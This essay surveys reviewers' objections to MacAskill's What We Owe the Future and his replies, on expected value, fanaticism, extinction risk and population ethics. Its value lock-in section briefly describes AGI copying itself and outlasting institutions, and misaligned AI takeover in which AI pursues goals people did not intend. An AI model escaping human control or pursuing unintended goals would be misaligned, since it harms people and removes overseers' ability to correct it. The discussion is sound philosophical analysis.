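# Reviewers' Objections to William MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, and His Replies

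## What the book argued and how reviewers received it in 2022

*What We Owe the Future* is a book of moral philosophy by William MacAskill, a Scottish associate professor at the University of Oxford at the time. It was published in the United States on 16 August 2022 and in Britain in September. MacAskill was already well known as a founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers, and that at first focused mostly on global poverty. In the book, he argues for longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is one of the key moral priorities of our time. He names advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as one of the main dangers to that future, and thinks it could lock in bad values for an extremely long time. Reviewers objected to his reasoning from small probabilities and vast future populations,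 his view that adding happy people makes the world better, and his choice of what to work on now.

### Premises

MacAskill argues that future people count, that there could be a great many of them, and that we can make their lives better.

MacAskill uses everyday examples to argue that future people count. In one, a hiker drops a glass bottle on a trail, and a child will later cut herself on the shards unless someone clears them up. Whether this would happen next week or next century seems to have no bearing on whether the hiker should clean up. MacAskill allows that people can give extra weight to family and fellow citizens, and that they owe something to contemporaries whose work benefits them. He claims only that future people matter significantly.

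If humanity lasts about a million years, as a typical mammal species does, and the population stays at its current size, about eighty trillion people are yet to be born, or ten thousand for each person now alive. If our descendants stay on Earth for the hundreds of millions of years that it remains habitable, MacAskill puts the ratio of future people to present people at a million to one. Settling other star systems would raise it much further.

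The claim that we can do anything for all these people most needs defending, and MacAskill spends most of chapters 2 to 7 defending it. He describes two ways of helping. People can ensure survival, by preventing extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Or they can bring about a trajectory change, a lasting change in how good civilisation is while it survives. Faster economic growth does not qualify by itself. In an August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation he co-founded, MacAskill said that growth has to level off eventually, so speeding it up only brings the plateau forward a little. He does worry about stagnation, a long period in which technological progress and growth slow or stop, because he thinks it would make extinction or collapse more likely and could leave society with worse values.

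Preventing extinction mostly allows people to exist who otherwise would not, so its long-run value depends on whether adding happy people is good in itself. Anyone who holds the intuition of neutrality denies that it is. Improving civilization's trajectory benefits people who will exist anyway, so its value does not depend on that question.

In an online question-and-answer thread he held at the book's launch, MacAskill agreed that it mostly does not address which of its recommended actions should come first. He wrote that answering that question would take a few more books, including one just on the size of the risk from AI.

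### Expected value

Much of the argument relies on expected value, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. If a lottery ticket costs £5 and has a one-in-ten chance of winning £100, its expected value is 0.1 × £100 + 0.9 × £0 = £10. On average the ticket is worth twice its price, even though nine in ten buyers win nothing.

MacAskill applies the same calculation to the lifespan of civilisation. A 10 percent chance of surviving 500 million years gives humanity a life expectancy of at least 50 million years. A 1 percent chance of surviving until the last conventional stars form, more than a trillion years from now, gives it a life expectancy of over ten billion years. The second possibility is a tenth as likely but contributes two hundred times as much, so on these figures nearly all of the expected future lies in a scenario with a 1 percent chance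 of happening. Kieran Setiya, a philosopher who reviewed the book for the Boston Review, was among those who asked how far anyone should follow such calculations.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

A huge future gives nobody a reason to act if the effects of today's actions fade out. To judge those effects, MacAskill considers the significance, persistence and contingency of the state of affairs that an event brings about. Significance is how much value that state adds per unit of time, persistence is how long it lasts, and contingency is how far it depends on the event rather than being something that would have happened anyway.

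MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, put this into symbols. Let T be how long the state of affairs lasts given the event, and V the total value it contributes. Let ΔT and ΔV be the differences that the event makes to each. Then:

- significance = ΔV / ΔT
- persistence = T
- contingency = ΔT / T

Multiply the three and everything cancels except ΔV, the value that the event added.

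The book's main historical case is the abolition of slavery, and invented numbers can illustrate how its framework applies. Suppose a year without slavery is one unit better than a year with it, and that abolition, once won, lasts a thousand years. If abolition would have come a century later without the campaigners, significance is 1, persistence is 1,000 and contingency is 100/1,000, or 0.1, so the campaign was worth 100 units. If slavery would have lasted the whole thousand years without them, contingency is 1 and the campaign was worth 1,000 units. With even odds on the two cases, the expected value is 550 units, of which 500 come from the second case.

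Much of the argument therefore depends on the history of abolition. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that nobody should be very confident that a society with today's technology would have banned slavery, and suggested even odds. His evidence is that abolitionist campaigning was largely confined to Britain, with some support in France and the United States. In the Netherlands, by some accounts the first modern economy, petitions against slavery drew almost no signatures. This is decent evidence that a rich commercial society does not automatically produce an abolition movement. But a high contingency score requires that no such movement would have appeared in the following few centuries, and the history is much weaker evidence for that.

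MacAskill and colleagues offer the framework as a heuristic. They warn that when the outcome is uncertain, multiplying together each factor's average will not in general give the right expected value.

### Value lock-in

MacAskill uses "value lock-in" to mean an event that makes a single system of values persist for an extremely long time. In the past, this has always been prevented because rulers died, their successors' values drifted, or rival powers conquered them. MacAskill thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a very wide range of tasks and act in the world much as people do, could remove these obstacles.

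The economist Robin Hanson quotes MacAskill's passages on value lock-in at length in a publication-day review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), before disputing them. MacAskill argues that because people can copy software almost perfectly, an AGI could move between machines, keep backups of itself and never age, so its goals could in principle outlast any human institution. People in power could exploit this by building AGI agents that share their aims, writing a fixed set of goals into a system, or "uploading" their own minds to run as software. AGI might also speed up technological progress so much that one country or company could pull far ahead of the rest. Once a single value system prevailed everywhere, it would have no competitors left to displace it.

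All of this could happen even if the AI worked as intended. In his 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill imagined ancient Rome on the verge of AGI. Even if the Romans kept the technology firmly under control, he would worry about what a Nero or a Caligula would do with it, and about a future in which slavery was normal. He thinks people today are morally better than the Romans but still very far from the best moral views, so even well-meaning people could do great harm by locking in their current beliefs.

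He distinguishes this danger from misaligned AI takeover, in which humans lose control to AI systems that pursue goals people did not intend. He gave such a takeover a probability of about 3 percent. He also classes takeover as a trajectory change, even if the AI kills everyone, because the AI systems would go on to build their own civilisation, which could be good or bad.

MacAskill recommends delay. Ideally, humanity would reach a stable, safe condition, which he calls the long reflection, and take as long as it needs to work out what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. He concedes that this is paradoxical, since people would have to lock in some institutions, such as protections for free speech, to stop anyone from locking in everything else.

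### "A" priority or "the" priority

Strong longtermism goes further than longtermism, holding that positively influencing the long-term future is *the* most important moral priority of our time. MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves had argued for it in a 2021 paper, *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, so readers had some reason to expect the book to do the same. In a forum comment before publication, MacAskill said that he would not be defending or promoting the strong view in the book. He agreed with his colleague Toby Ord that "longtermist" should work like "environmentalist", which describes someone who cares a great deal about the environment but doesn't think it is the only thing that matters. On launch day he said the book was about longtermism in its "weak" form.

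MacAskill gave 80,000 Hours two reasons for stopping at the weaker claim. The first was that the difference hardly matters in practice yet. He guessed that society spends about 0.1 percent of its resources on protecting future generations, and said he would be very happy to see 1 percent. The second was that he is much more confident of the weaker claim and less willing to defend the stronger one in public.

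Two critics suspected that MacAskill had a further reason for preferring the weaker definition. In Salon's *Selling “longtermism”* (2022), Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, cited a 2019 forum post in which MacAskill compared definitions. By Torres's account, MacAskill wrote that the stronger view was "probably right", but preferred the weaker definition because it would appeal to policymakers and the public, and because persuading them of it would achieve most of what longtermists want. Alexander Zaitchik, in The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* (2022), called the book the public-facing version of the 2021 paper and complained that MacAskill had left the distinction between the two views to an appendix.

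The 2019 post shows that public appeal influenced the choice of words. It is harder to conclude that the stated thesis is a front, because a person can think a claim is probably right without being sure enough to build a book on it. A more useful question is whether the book's premises allow a reader who accepts them to stop at "a" priority. MacAskill answers that he is arguing about the next bit of spending, not all of it, and admits he does not know whether the longtermist case would stop holding at 1 percent of society's resources, at 10 percent or at half.

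### The reviews

The book received enormous publicity. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2022) listed coverage in the New Yorker, Wired, NPR and the BBC, and joked that if the point of a book is a public relations campaign, then MacAskill is the greatest English writer since Shakespeare.

Reviews ranged from high praise to scorn. In the Guardian on 25 August, Burkeman (2022), in *What We Owe the Future by William MacAskill review*, called it "the most inspiring book on 'ethical living' I've ever read". The next day, Barton Swaim criticised the book's quality in the Wall Street Journal, saying that it was full of "highfalutin truisms, cockamamie analogies and complex discussions leading nowhere" and that MacAskill owed readers an apology. Torres had raised a political objection in Salon on 20 August, asking whose future MacAskill had in mind and whether it included indigenous peoples, the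 world's Muslims or the Global South. Torres's second Salon article, on 10 September, was about salesmanship. Besides discussing definitions, Torres pointed out that the book barely mentions the vast populations of digital people found in other longtermist writing. MacAskill had said that he ran out of space, but Torres guessed that he was afraid of putting readers off.

Zaitchik's review in The New Republic also made a political argument, and added an ecological one. He presented longtermism as a philosophy that suits its billionaire backers, argued that the planet's physical limits rule out the endless growth it depends on, and found MacAskill far too relaxed about extreme warming and nuclear war. He also thought the book's advice on which values to spread amounted to platitudes. Most of these objections apply to longtermism in general, and few concern AI.

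### Which critics MacAskill answered

In the launch thread, a reader asked MacAskill whether his team had a plan for negative publicity. He replied that some criticism, such as Setiya's review, was well worth engaging with. He thought it was often best not to engage with criticism that was clearly a misrepresentation or a straw man, but did not name the critics he had in mind.

Another participant immediately asked to whom the misrepresentation was supposed to be clear. If only MacAskill's own side could see it, the commenter argued, the rule was a convenient excuse for ignoring critics, and misconceptions would spread in the meantime. Torres kept writing for large audiences, and as far as the commenter knew, no effective altruist had replied in a mainstream outlet. The commenter urged MacAskill or another prominent longtermist to send a response to Salon itself, because many readers would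 take silence as damning. Torres reports in Salon, however, that MacAskill used the phrase "attacking a straw man" in an NPR interview that mentioned Torres's criticisms.

The commenter had a point, because the rule makes MacAskill the judge of who has misread him. It also means that when he doesn't reply to a criticism, outsiders can't tell whether he thought it was unfair or had no good answer.

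## Small probabilities and vast populations

### Setiya's two rescues

In *The New Moral Mathematics* (Boston Review, August 2022), Kieran Setiya imagines a choice between saving a million people today and lowering the probability of premature human extinction by 0.0001 percent, or one in a million. He argues that a utilitarian, who aims to maximise total wellbeing, must choose the second and let the million die.

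His figures are modest by longtermist standards. He supposes that humanity lasts another million years at a tenth of its present population of 8 billion. That means 800 million people at a time, and if each lives for about a century, there is room for 10,000 such generations, or 8 trillion people. The comparison is then:

- cutting the risk: 8 trillion × 1/1,000,000 = 8 million lives in expectation
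- the rescue today: 1 million lives, for certain

Cutting the risk comes out eight times better. The two acts are equal when the cut in risk is 1 million ÷ 8 trillion, or one in eight million. With MacAskill's figure of eighty trillion future people, the break-even point drops to one in eighty million.

The calculation is right only if the probability of extinction falls by one in a million in absolute terms. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1 percent and somebody removes a millionth of that risk. The probability then falls by one in a hundred million, which saves 80,000 lives in expectation. Rescuing the million people would be far better.

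Setiya adds that utilitarians would have to kill a million people to get the same reduction in risk, so long as the killing had no other bad effects. But he grants that effective altruists need not be utilitarians, and that their altruism respects other people's rights. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours much the same thing. Because he gives some weight to moral theories on which the ends don't always justify the means, he thinks people should often refuse to violate rights even when violating them would do the most good. This answers the objection about killing but doesn't settle the choice between the two rescues, because a donor who pays for one of them violates nobody's rights.

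### Harford's food bank

In *What We Owe the Future by William MacAskill*, his review for the Financial Times, the economist Tim Harford (2022) asks how anyone could justify giving £10 to a food bank today if MacAskill is right, when a charitable trust could let the money grow for centuries and then spend it on future generations. He also asks whether people must now live at subsistence level so that their distant descendants can thrive. Harford notes that writers on climate change have analysed such questions in great depth, and he is surprised that MacAskill dismisses them in a few sentences. Jeremy Cherfas quotes the key passage of Harford's review in a short blog post, *What We Owe The Future*.

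Suppose the trust earns 2 percent a year after inflation. After 500 years, the £10 will have grown to £10 × 1.02^500, or about £200,000. Discounting reverses this calculation, so at a discount rate of 2 percent, £200,000 in 500 years is worth about £10 today.

Economists discount money because people can invest it. Discounting wellbeing merely because it comes later is much more controversial. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the jurist Richard Posner does this, at about 2 percent a year. At that rate, a life 500 years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today, and MacAskill thinks this is clearly wrong. But rejecting the discount makes Harford's question harder to answer, because the people who would receive the £200,000 count in full.

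James Broughel made a similar objection in an Econlib review. He argued that investing one's spare income may be more longtermist than buying malaria nets, because the wealth would raise living standards for later generations. He also cited the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that treating generations more equally could require a country to invest two-thirds or more of its national income.

The investment argument has limits. At 2 percent for 10,000 years, £10 would become more pounds than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the growth must stop long before the timescales that most interest MacAskill. The trust is also useless if humanity goes extinct before the trustees spend the money, so a longtermist can sensibly spend money now on preventing extinction. But these limits don't justify giving to the food bank. That requires some other reason, such as a special obligation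 to people alive today, which MacAskill's weaker thesis allows.

MacAskill admits that he has no principled answer to the question about subsistence. He told 80,000 Hours that any constant discount rate above zero gives distant people almost no weight, while a rate of zero makes them overwhelmingly important. He favours a rate that declines over time, but the answer then depends on how many future people there turn out to be. He is sympathetic to the idea that, in principle, people should do as much as they can, but he says that society is nowhere near that point. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) observe in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case for longtermism concerns only a small set of risks and choices, and the value of doing a little more at present. On that reading, a person can accept the case without thinking that everyone should live at subsistence level.

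### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

Setiya's calculation belongs to a family of cases that trouble philosophers who use expected value. In one, Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to repay you with an astronomical amount of happiness. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying. But however small the chance that the stranger is honest, a large enough promised reward has a greater expected value than the wallet. Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean ranking a tiny probability of an enormous good above a large good that is nearly certain.

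MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that it seems very intuitive to save one life for certain rather than take a gamble with odds of one in a trillion trillion trillion or worse, even if the gamble has the higher expected value. But he conceded that every decision theory that implies this also has some other very counterintuitive result.

The difficulty becomes clear if someone approaches the gamble in small steps. They start with a certainty of saving one life, swap it for a 99 percent chance of saving ten, then swap that for a 98 percent chance of saving a hundred, and so on. Each swap gives up a hundredth of the remaining probability for ten times as many lives, and each looks like an improvement. After 2,000 swaps, the chance of saving anyone is about two in a billion. To avoid fanaticism, a theory has to reject one of these swaps or accept that a series of improvements can leave things worse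 than at the start. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism sets out this dilemma and others, and reports his view that the alternatives are probably worse than fanaticism.

MacAskill's main reply is that longtermism doesn't depend on solving the puzzle. On Spencer Greenberg's podcast Clearer Thinking, in the episode *Estimating the long-term impact of our actions today* (2022), he said he would certainly not be promoting these ideas if they relied on a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of helping 10^60 people. He added that anyone who accepted that argument should also pursue even smaller probabilities of infinite value, yet he doesn't see many people founding seminaries to work out how to produce heaven on earth.

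The risks MacAskill has in mind are much larger. He put the chance of a third world war in his lifetime at 20 percent, or perhaps one in three, and the chance that an engineered pandemic ends civilisation at about 0.5 percent. He told 80,000 Hours that the second figure is about the same as his own chance of dying in a car crash. Someone with power, whom he declined to name, had told him that even a 5 percent chance of catastrophe was small enough to ignore, and MacAskill wondered whether this person took out insurance.

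In her review for the magazine Asterisk, also titled *What We Owe The Future*, the journalist Kelsey Piper agrees that MacAskill doesn't argue in the style of Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. She says she knows that he doesn't believe in pursuing one-in-a-billion chances. But she thinks the book's focus invites that reading, because MacAskill spends so long on the size of the future and often seems content to show that people *can* influence it, without estimating the odds that they will succeed. This is a fair complaint, because an argument from expected value depends on the probability of success as well as the stakes.

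MacAskill's reply also does not resolve Setiya's example. He told 80,000 Hours that a probability of one in a million, the figure Setiya used, is "not so small" as to raise these problems. If MacAskill wants to save the million people alive today, he needs another reason. He might appeal to the special relationships he thinks people have with their contemporaries, but he would have to explain how these can outweigh an eightfold difference in lives.

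MacAskill may not want to resist very hard, since he told Greenberg that strong longtermism is more likely true than not, though he was defending only the weaker view in public. He had doubts because people may have no predictable way of affecting the distant future, some risk of extinction may be impossible to remove, and it may be a mistake to think of ethics as promoting an impartial good at all.

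### One person's chance

Greenberg accepted that the risks are large, but asked how likely one particular person is to make the difference. A 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe does not mean that one person has a 0.5 percent chance of preventing it.

Suppose 10,000 people work on engineered pandemics, and together they remove a tenth of MacAskill's 0.5 percent risk. Then:

- the chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 200
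- the chance that the group prevents it is 1 in 2,000
- each member's average share of that chance is 1 in 20 million

MacAskill says that the probabilities aren't tiny. His estimates support the first of these figures, but the second depends on how much a group can achieve. He told Greenberg that a committed group could "probably" cut the risk of a third world war from 20 percent to 18 percent, but he offered no evidence for this.

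MacAskill defends the third figure separately. He says people wear seatbelts on a one-mile drive, though their chance of dying is about one in 300 million, and join protests that will almost certainly turn out the same way without them. He adds that it would be strange if a group were right to act while every one of its members was wrong to take part.

The seatbelt is a weak comparison. Fastening one takes a second, and a driver does it thousands of times, so the habit has a reasonable chance of mattering to that driver over a lifetime. Someone who devotes a career to pandemic prevention gives up far more and gets one try. The point about groups is much better. If a joint project is worth everything its contributors put into it, the low chance that any one of them makes a difference is not by itself an objection. The same is true of elections and climate campaigns that have nothing to do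 with longtermism.

Greenberg also worried about where the numbers come from. Statisticians can calculate how often seatbelts save lives, but an estimate of a one-in-a-million chance of stopping a world war is a guess. He would rather take a one-in-a-hundred chance of a smaller success if he had good reason to believe the figure. MacAskill largely agreed. He said it would not be "insane at all" to choose the more robust option, though he worried that people who always did so would never work on anything hard to measure, such as early policy on new technologies.

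He also described the optimiser's curse, which makes the problem worse. If someone estimates the value of ten projects and picks the highest, that project probably came first partly because its value was overestimated. The rougher the estimates, the further its true value is likely to fall below the estimate. This objection is therefore stronger than the one about tiny probabilities, and MacAskill's examples of seatbelts and car crashes don't answer it.

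### Thorstad and the size of the prize

Setiya and MacAskill both assume that humanity could last a very long time if it gets through the present dangers. In his 2023 paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad examined what follows if that assumption is false.

Let each century that humanity survives be worth v, and let r be the chance of extinction in every century, including this one. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

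v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

Now suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century goes up by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The gain is

fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out exactly, because when the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove but less of a future to save. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, and removing all of it is worth one century, which is a great deal but far less than a million years. Thorstad also considers centuries that become more valuable over time. If they are worth v, 2v, 3v and so on, the gain rises to fv/r, which is five times as much when r is 20 percent.

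MacAskill had raised the same possibility with Greenberg. He said that if a 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction never went away, humanity's life expectancy would be thousands of years rather than millions. In Thorstad's model, it would be closer to one thousand years. A risk of 0.1 percent a year is about 9.5 percent a century, which makes the future worth about 9.5v, where v is the value of one century.

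With that risk, surviving this century is worth about 10.5 centuries of human life, or 8.4 billion people at 800 million per century. A one-in-a-million cut in the risk then saves 8,400 lives in expectation, so the utilitarian in Setiya's example should rescue the million people instead. Trajectory changes also lose value, because better values can't benefit anyone after civilisation has ended.

Longtermists can reply that the risk won't stay constant. Perhaps humanity is going through an unusually dangerous period and will become much safer once it learns to manage new technologies. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.01 percent in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000v, and removing a tenth of this century's risk adds 0.1 × 0.2 × 10,000v = 200v, compared with 0.1v in the constant-risk model.

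But the gain is large only if the danger passes quickly. If the 20 percent risk lasts for ten centuries, the same effort this century adds about 27v. If it lasts for fifty, the gain is back to roughly 0.1v, because humanity will almost certainly go extinct before it reaches safety. MacAskill told Greenberg it was "pretty plausible" that a mature civilisation could make the risk very low, though he allowed that some structural reason might prevent it. His case for giving extinction such high priority depends on that low risk being more than a remote possibility, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction risk over thousands of years.

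### Strong longtermism restated

Greaves and MacAskill had already discussed fanaticism in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, they consider it one of the most pressing objections to their view. The *Summary* gives the example of spending a billion dollars on aligning superintelligent AI for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, when the same money would almost certainly help many people if spent elsewhere. One of their answers is that rejecting fanaticism also has implausible consequences, so perhaps people should accept it. MacAskill was less bold in his 2022 interviews, where he preferred to say that the issue doesn't arise.

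Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) included a chapter by Greaves and MacAskill with the same title in *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection by supporters and critics of the view.

Suppose the catastrophe in the billion-dollar example is extinction, and a good health charity can save a life for $5,000. The charity would save 200,000 people with the money. With Setiya's figure of 8 trillion future people, the AI project would save 80 million in expectation, four hundred times as many. With a constant extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, the project would save only about 84,000 in expectation. The charity would then be the better choice, even for someone willing to bet on a 1-in-100,000 chance.

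## Setiya's objection about people who may never exist

In Setiya's comparison of two rescues, nearly all of the 8 million lives on the longtermist side are those of people who don't exist yet and never will if humanity dies out. He argues that MacAskill's conclusions depend on contentious claims in population ethics, the branch of philosophy about choices that affect how many people will exist and who they will be. The large numbers count only if adding happy people makes the world better in itself.

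On the total view, each extra happy life makes the world better, because the value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing in it. Setiya defends the intuition of neutrality, on which adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. The philosopher John Broome, who ends up rejecting neutrality, explains its appeal with a couple who could have a child with a good life but stay childless because they would be happier that way. Few people think the couple do wrong. Most would say they had no moral reason to have the child, not even one outweighed by their own happiness.

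City Journal quotes Setiya as saying that people should welcome someone's existence once that person is born, but needn't have thought beforehand that it would improve the world. Its reviewer asks how adding something good and nothing bad could fail to be an improvement. But parents can delight in their daughter without thinking that the world was missing her before she was conceived.

Neutrality reverses the comparison between the two rescues. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, cutting the risk by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation instead of 8 million. Rescuing a million people today then saves 125 times as many lives as cutting the risk, rather than one-eighth as many. To match that, a project would have to cut the probability of extinction by one in 8,000.

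Some projects might still be justified by their benefits to people now alive. If the engineered pandemic MacAskill fears would kill everyone, cutting its risk, which he puts at 0.5 percent, by a tenth would save an expected 4 million of them (8 billion × 1/2,000). Under neutrality, a minuscule reduction in risk doesn't justify unlimited sacrifice, but the case for preventing pandemics remains strong.

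### Killing 99 percent

The New York Review of Books recounts a case that the philosopher Derek Parfit posed in 1984, which compares world peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. *Neutrality about creating good lives*, by the philosopher Katie Steele (2022), quotes Setiya's reply that many people would think the opposite.

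With 8 billion people alive, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion and the larger one also kills the remaining 80 million. If only those lives matter, the step from peace to the smaller war is 99 times as bad as the step from the smaller war to extinction. If Setiya's 8 trillion future people count too, and the survivors of the smaller war would recover, the second step is about a thousand times as bad as the first.

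The blogger Doug Belshaw, in *Population ethics*, quotes Setiya as saying he is alarmed that MacAskill isn't more alarmed. A study that MacAskill commissioned found that society would probably survive even a war that killed 99 percent of people, so the trillions of people to come would be safe. MacAskill can find such a war as terrible as Setiya does and still think extinction is far worse. But anyone who ranks dangers by their effect on the next million years will spend less time on a war that society would survive, and Setiya has reason to object to that.

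### Three worlds

The book's main argument against neutrality comes from Broome. The philosopher Pete Wolfendale (2022), in *practical reasoning*, describes MacAskill's version. A woman has a vitamin deficiency, and any child she conceives now will have migraines. She can have no child, have one now, or take supplements and have a healthy child later. If having no child is exactly as good as having either child, then having one child must be exactly as good as having the other, but waiting is clearly better.

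If she waits, though, she will have a different child, so having a child now isn't worse for the one with migraines. Steele gives a version that avoids this complication. Each number is one person's wellbeing:

- World A: 2, 3, and the third person never exists
- World B: 2, 3, 4
- World C: 2, 3, 5

If A and B are equally good, and A and C are equally good, then B and C are equally good. But C is better than B for the third person and no worse for anyone else.

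Setiya answers that neutrality makes A "on a par" with B and C, not equal to them. He compares this to choosing between life as a poet and life as a philosopher, where perhaps neither is better. If the two were exactly equal, a small pay rise for philosophers would make the philosopher's life better, but it doesn't seem to. In the same way, C can be better than B while both are on a par with A. Others have also discussed this idea. Qizilbash (2017), for example, defends parity views of adding people against Broome.

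Setiya's answer works because the argument refutes a claim that neutralists don't have to make, that adding a person leaves the world's value exactly unchanged. Steele says all sides accept Broome's point that neutrality has to mean something other than equality.

Other critics avoid the contradiction differently. Melinda Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, grants that Broome defeats unrestricted neutrality but keeps a narrower form of exact equality, in which adding a person is neutral only if no other outcome would be better for that person. World C is then exactly as good as A, and the rule doesn't cover B while C is possible. The drawback is that the same modest life can be a neutral addition or a bad one, depending on what else the parents could have done. Wolfendale thinks MacAskill overlooks conditional obligations, such as "if you have a child, have one without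 migraines". A couple can accept that rule without having a view on whether they should have a child.

### Chappell's rejoinder

In *Puzzles for Everyone*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that Setiya offers a false choice between total utilitarianism and neutrality, and mentions the drawbacks of only one. MacAskill's longtermism is in any case much weaker than total utilitarianism.

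Chappell argues that neutrality implies that a future utopia is no better than a barren rock, and that a good enough party for everyone now alive could more than make up for the loss of all future generations. He suggests that anyone tempted by the party imagine that Cleopatra made the decision.

The party example is less damaging to Setiya than it looks. If a world with future generations is merely on a par with one without them, it follows only that the party and extinction are no worse than no party and a long future, not that they are better. Neutralists can also object to any extinction that kills people or ruins their plans. But if everyone now alive freely chose to have the party and no children, a neutralist would have to say that nothing had gone wrong in terms of wellbeing, which many people will find very hard to accept.

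Chappell also points out that people face the same trade-off between quantity and quality within a single life, and that they aren't neutral about quantity in that case, since almost everyone would rather have more years of bliss than die now. This comparison is weaker, because death deprives an existing person of those years, whereas someone who is never conceived loses nothing.

### Alexander and the repugnant conclusion

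The total view has a well-known problem of its own, which Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. It implies that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, explains how a series of apparent improvements leads to this conclusion. On his scale, 100 is the happiest possible life and 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad.

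- World A has 5 billion people at 100.
- World B adds 5 billion people at 80, at no cost to anyone else.
- World C has 10 billion people at 95, which is more equal than B and better on average.

Repeating these steps eventually gives an enormous population with a wellbeing of 0.01 each. Alexander stops at a trillion people, but on the total view that world is worse than World A, because its wellbeing adds up to only 10 billion units, compared with 500 billion in World A. It would need more than 50 trillion people to have a higher total.

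MacAskill leans towards accepting the conclusion. He was one of 29 philosophers who signed a statement that it shouldn't be a decisive reason to reject a theory. But *We owe the future, but why?*, by the writer Erik Hoel, quotes him as saying that nobody should be extremely confident in any view in population ethics. Because of that uncertainty, he adopts what Michael Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, describes as a critical-level view with a low but positive level. On such a view, the value a life adds is its wellbeing minus a set level. If the level is 5, a life at 80 adds 75 and a life at 4 subtracts 1. This makes little difference to the value of a happy future. But adding a hundred people at 4 subtracts 100, while adding one person in agony at −90 subtracts 95. The view therefore has the ugly consequence that creating the person in agony is better than creating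 a hundred people whose lives are worth living.

Alexander's own response was "Just don't create new people!" In the review, he suggested that it is neutral to slightly bad to create people whose lives are good but below average. This view can also favour creating a few miserable people over many fairly happy ones. After a reader pointed this out, he settled on something closer to neutrality. He wrote that morality forbids creating people with lives worse than nothing and has no rule about creating happy ones. If every set of principles leads to terrible conclusions when taken far enough, he would rather stay in World A and refuse the first step.

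This is a reasonable response to a paradox, since Alexander is more certain that the conclusion is bad than that every step is right. If A and B are on a par, he can even reasonably stay with A, because B is not better. But as Chappell says, parity also makes the vast, drab world on a par with A, not worse. Ranking utopia above both the drab world and a barren rock requires another theory. Chappell suggests one on which the value of an extra life varies with circumstances, or one on which only excellent lives count as improvements, but he admits that such views have serious problems too.

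### Neutrality's appetite

Broome accepts that neutrality can mean parity, but argues that it is then "greedy", meaning that adding people can make a change neutral overall even if everyone else gains or loses from it. Steele uses this to argue that accepting neutrality doesn't let anyone avoid longtermist conclusions that demand a lot of us.

Suppose ten people each have a wellbeing of 10. Add a hundred people at 0, the bottom of the neutral range, and the new world is on a par with the old one. Now put all 110 people at 1. Total wellbeing rises from 100 to 110, so if the better of two populations of the same size is the one with more total wellbeing, this third world is better than the second. It therefore can't be worse than the first, even though the original ten people have lost nine-tenths of their wellbeing.

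Greediness also works in the other direction. If we start with ten people at 1, adding a hundred at 11 is again neutral. Moving everyone to 10 then lowers the total from 1,110 to 1,100, so this third world is worse than the second and can't be better than the first. Going from ten people who barely enjoy life to 110 who are thriving would therefore not be an improvement.

Steele says that, by the same reasoning, world peace is plausibly not better than extinction. Peace would be a huge gain for people now alive, but it would also bring vast numbers of extra lives, which would prevent that gain from making peace better overall. This is a serious problem for Setiya, who treats it as obvious that peace is better.

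Neutrality is still less demanding than the total view. On the total view, the ten people's loss makes the world better, while on neutrality it only avoids making the world worse, so nobody has to accept the sacrifice to create more people. Steele also allows that some version of neutrality may be defensible. In the abstract of a talk, she recommends that people who want to resist longtermism dispute its empirical assumptions instead. She later wrote a chapter on longtermism and neutrality for *Essays on Longtermism*.

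### Plant and Malde

Plant, reviewing the book in the philosophy journal Utilitas, objects to how MacAskill presents all this to general readers. MacAskill calls his premises simple and not particularly controversial, but Plant says MacAskill dismisses neutrality quickly and spends only about four pages defending the total view, which many philosophers reject outright. Distant strangers exist whatever we do, whereas nearly everyone in the far future is hypothetical. Plant thinks MacAskill should have asked readers to accept that hypothetical people count, a claim they would have doubted more than "future people count".

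Plant also doubts that anyone can make future people's lives go better. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when people conceive children. If a policy leads to Bob being born instead of Angela, it hasn't improved life for either of them. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

Jack Malde, who blogs about economics and ethics, replied that Plant had overstated the damage. Malde argued that neutrality makes extinction less important but still leaves longtermists plenty to do, such as mitigating climate change, designing better institutions and aligning AI. To address the non-identity problem, he imagined a government burying millions of landmines set to explode in 200 years. The policy would change who is born, so it might make no particular person worse off, but it would obviously be wrong.

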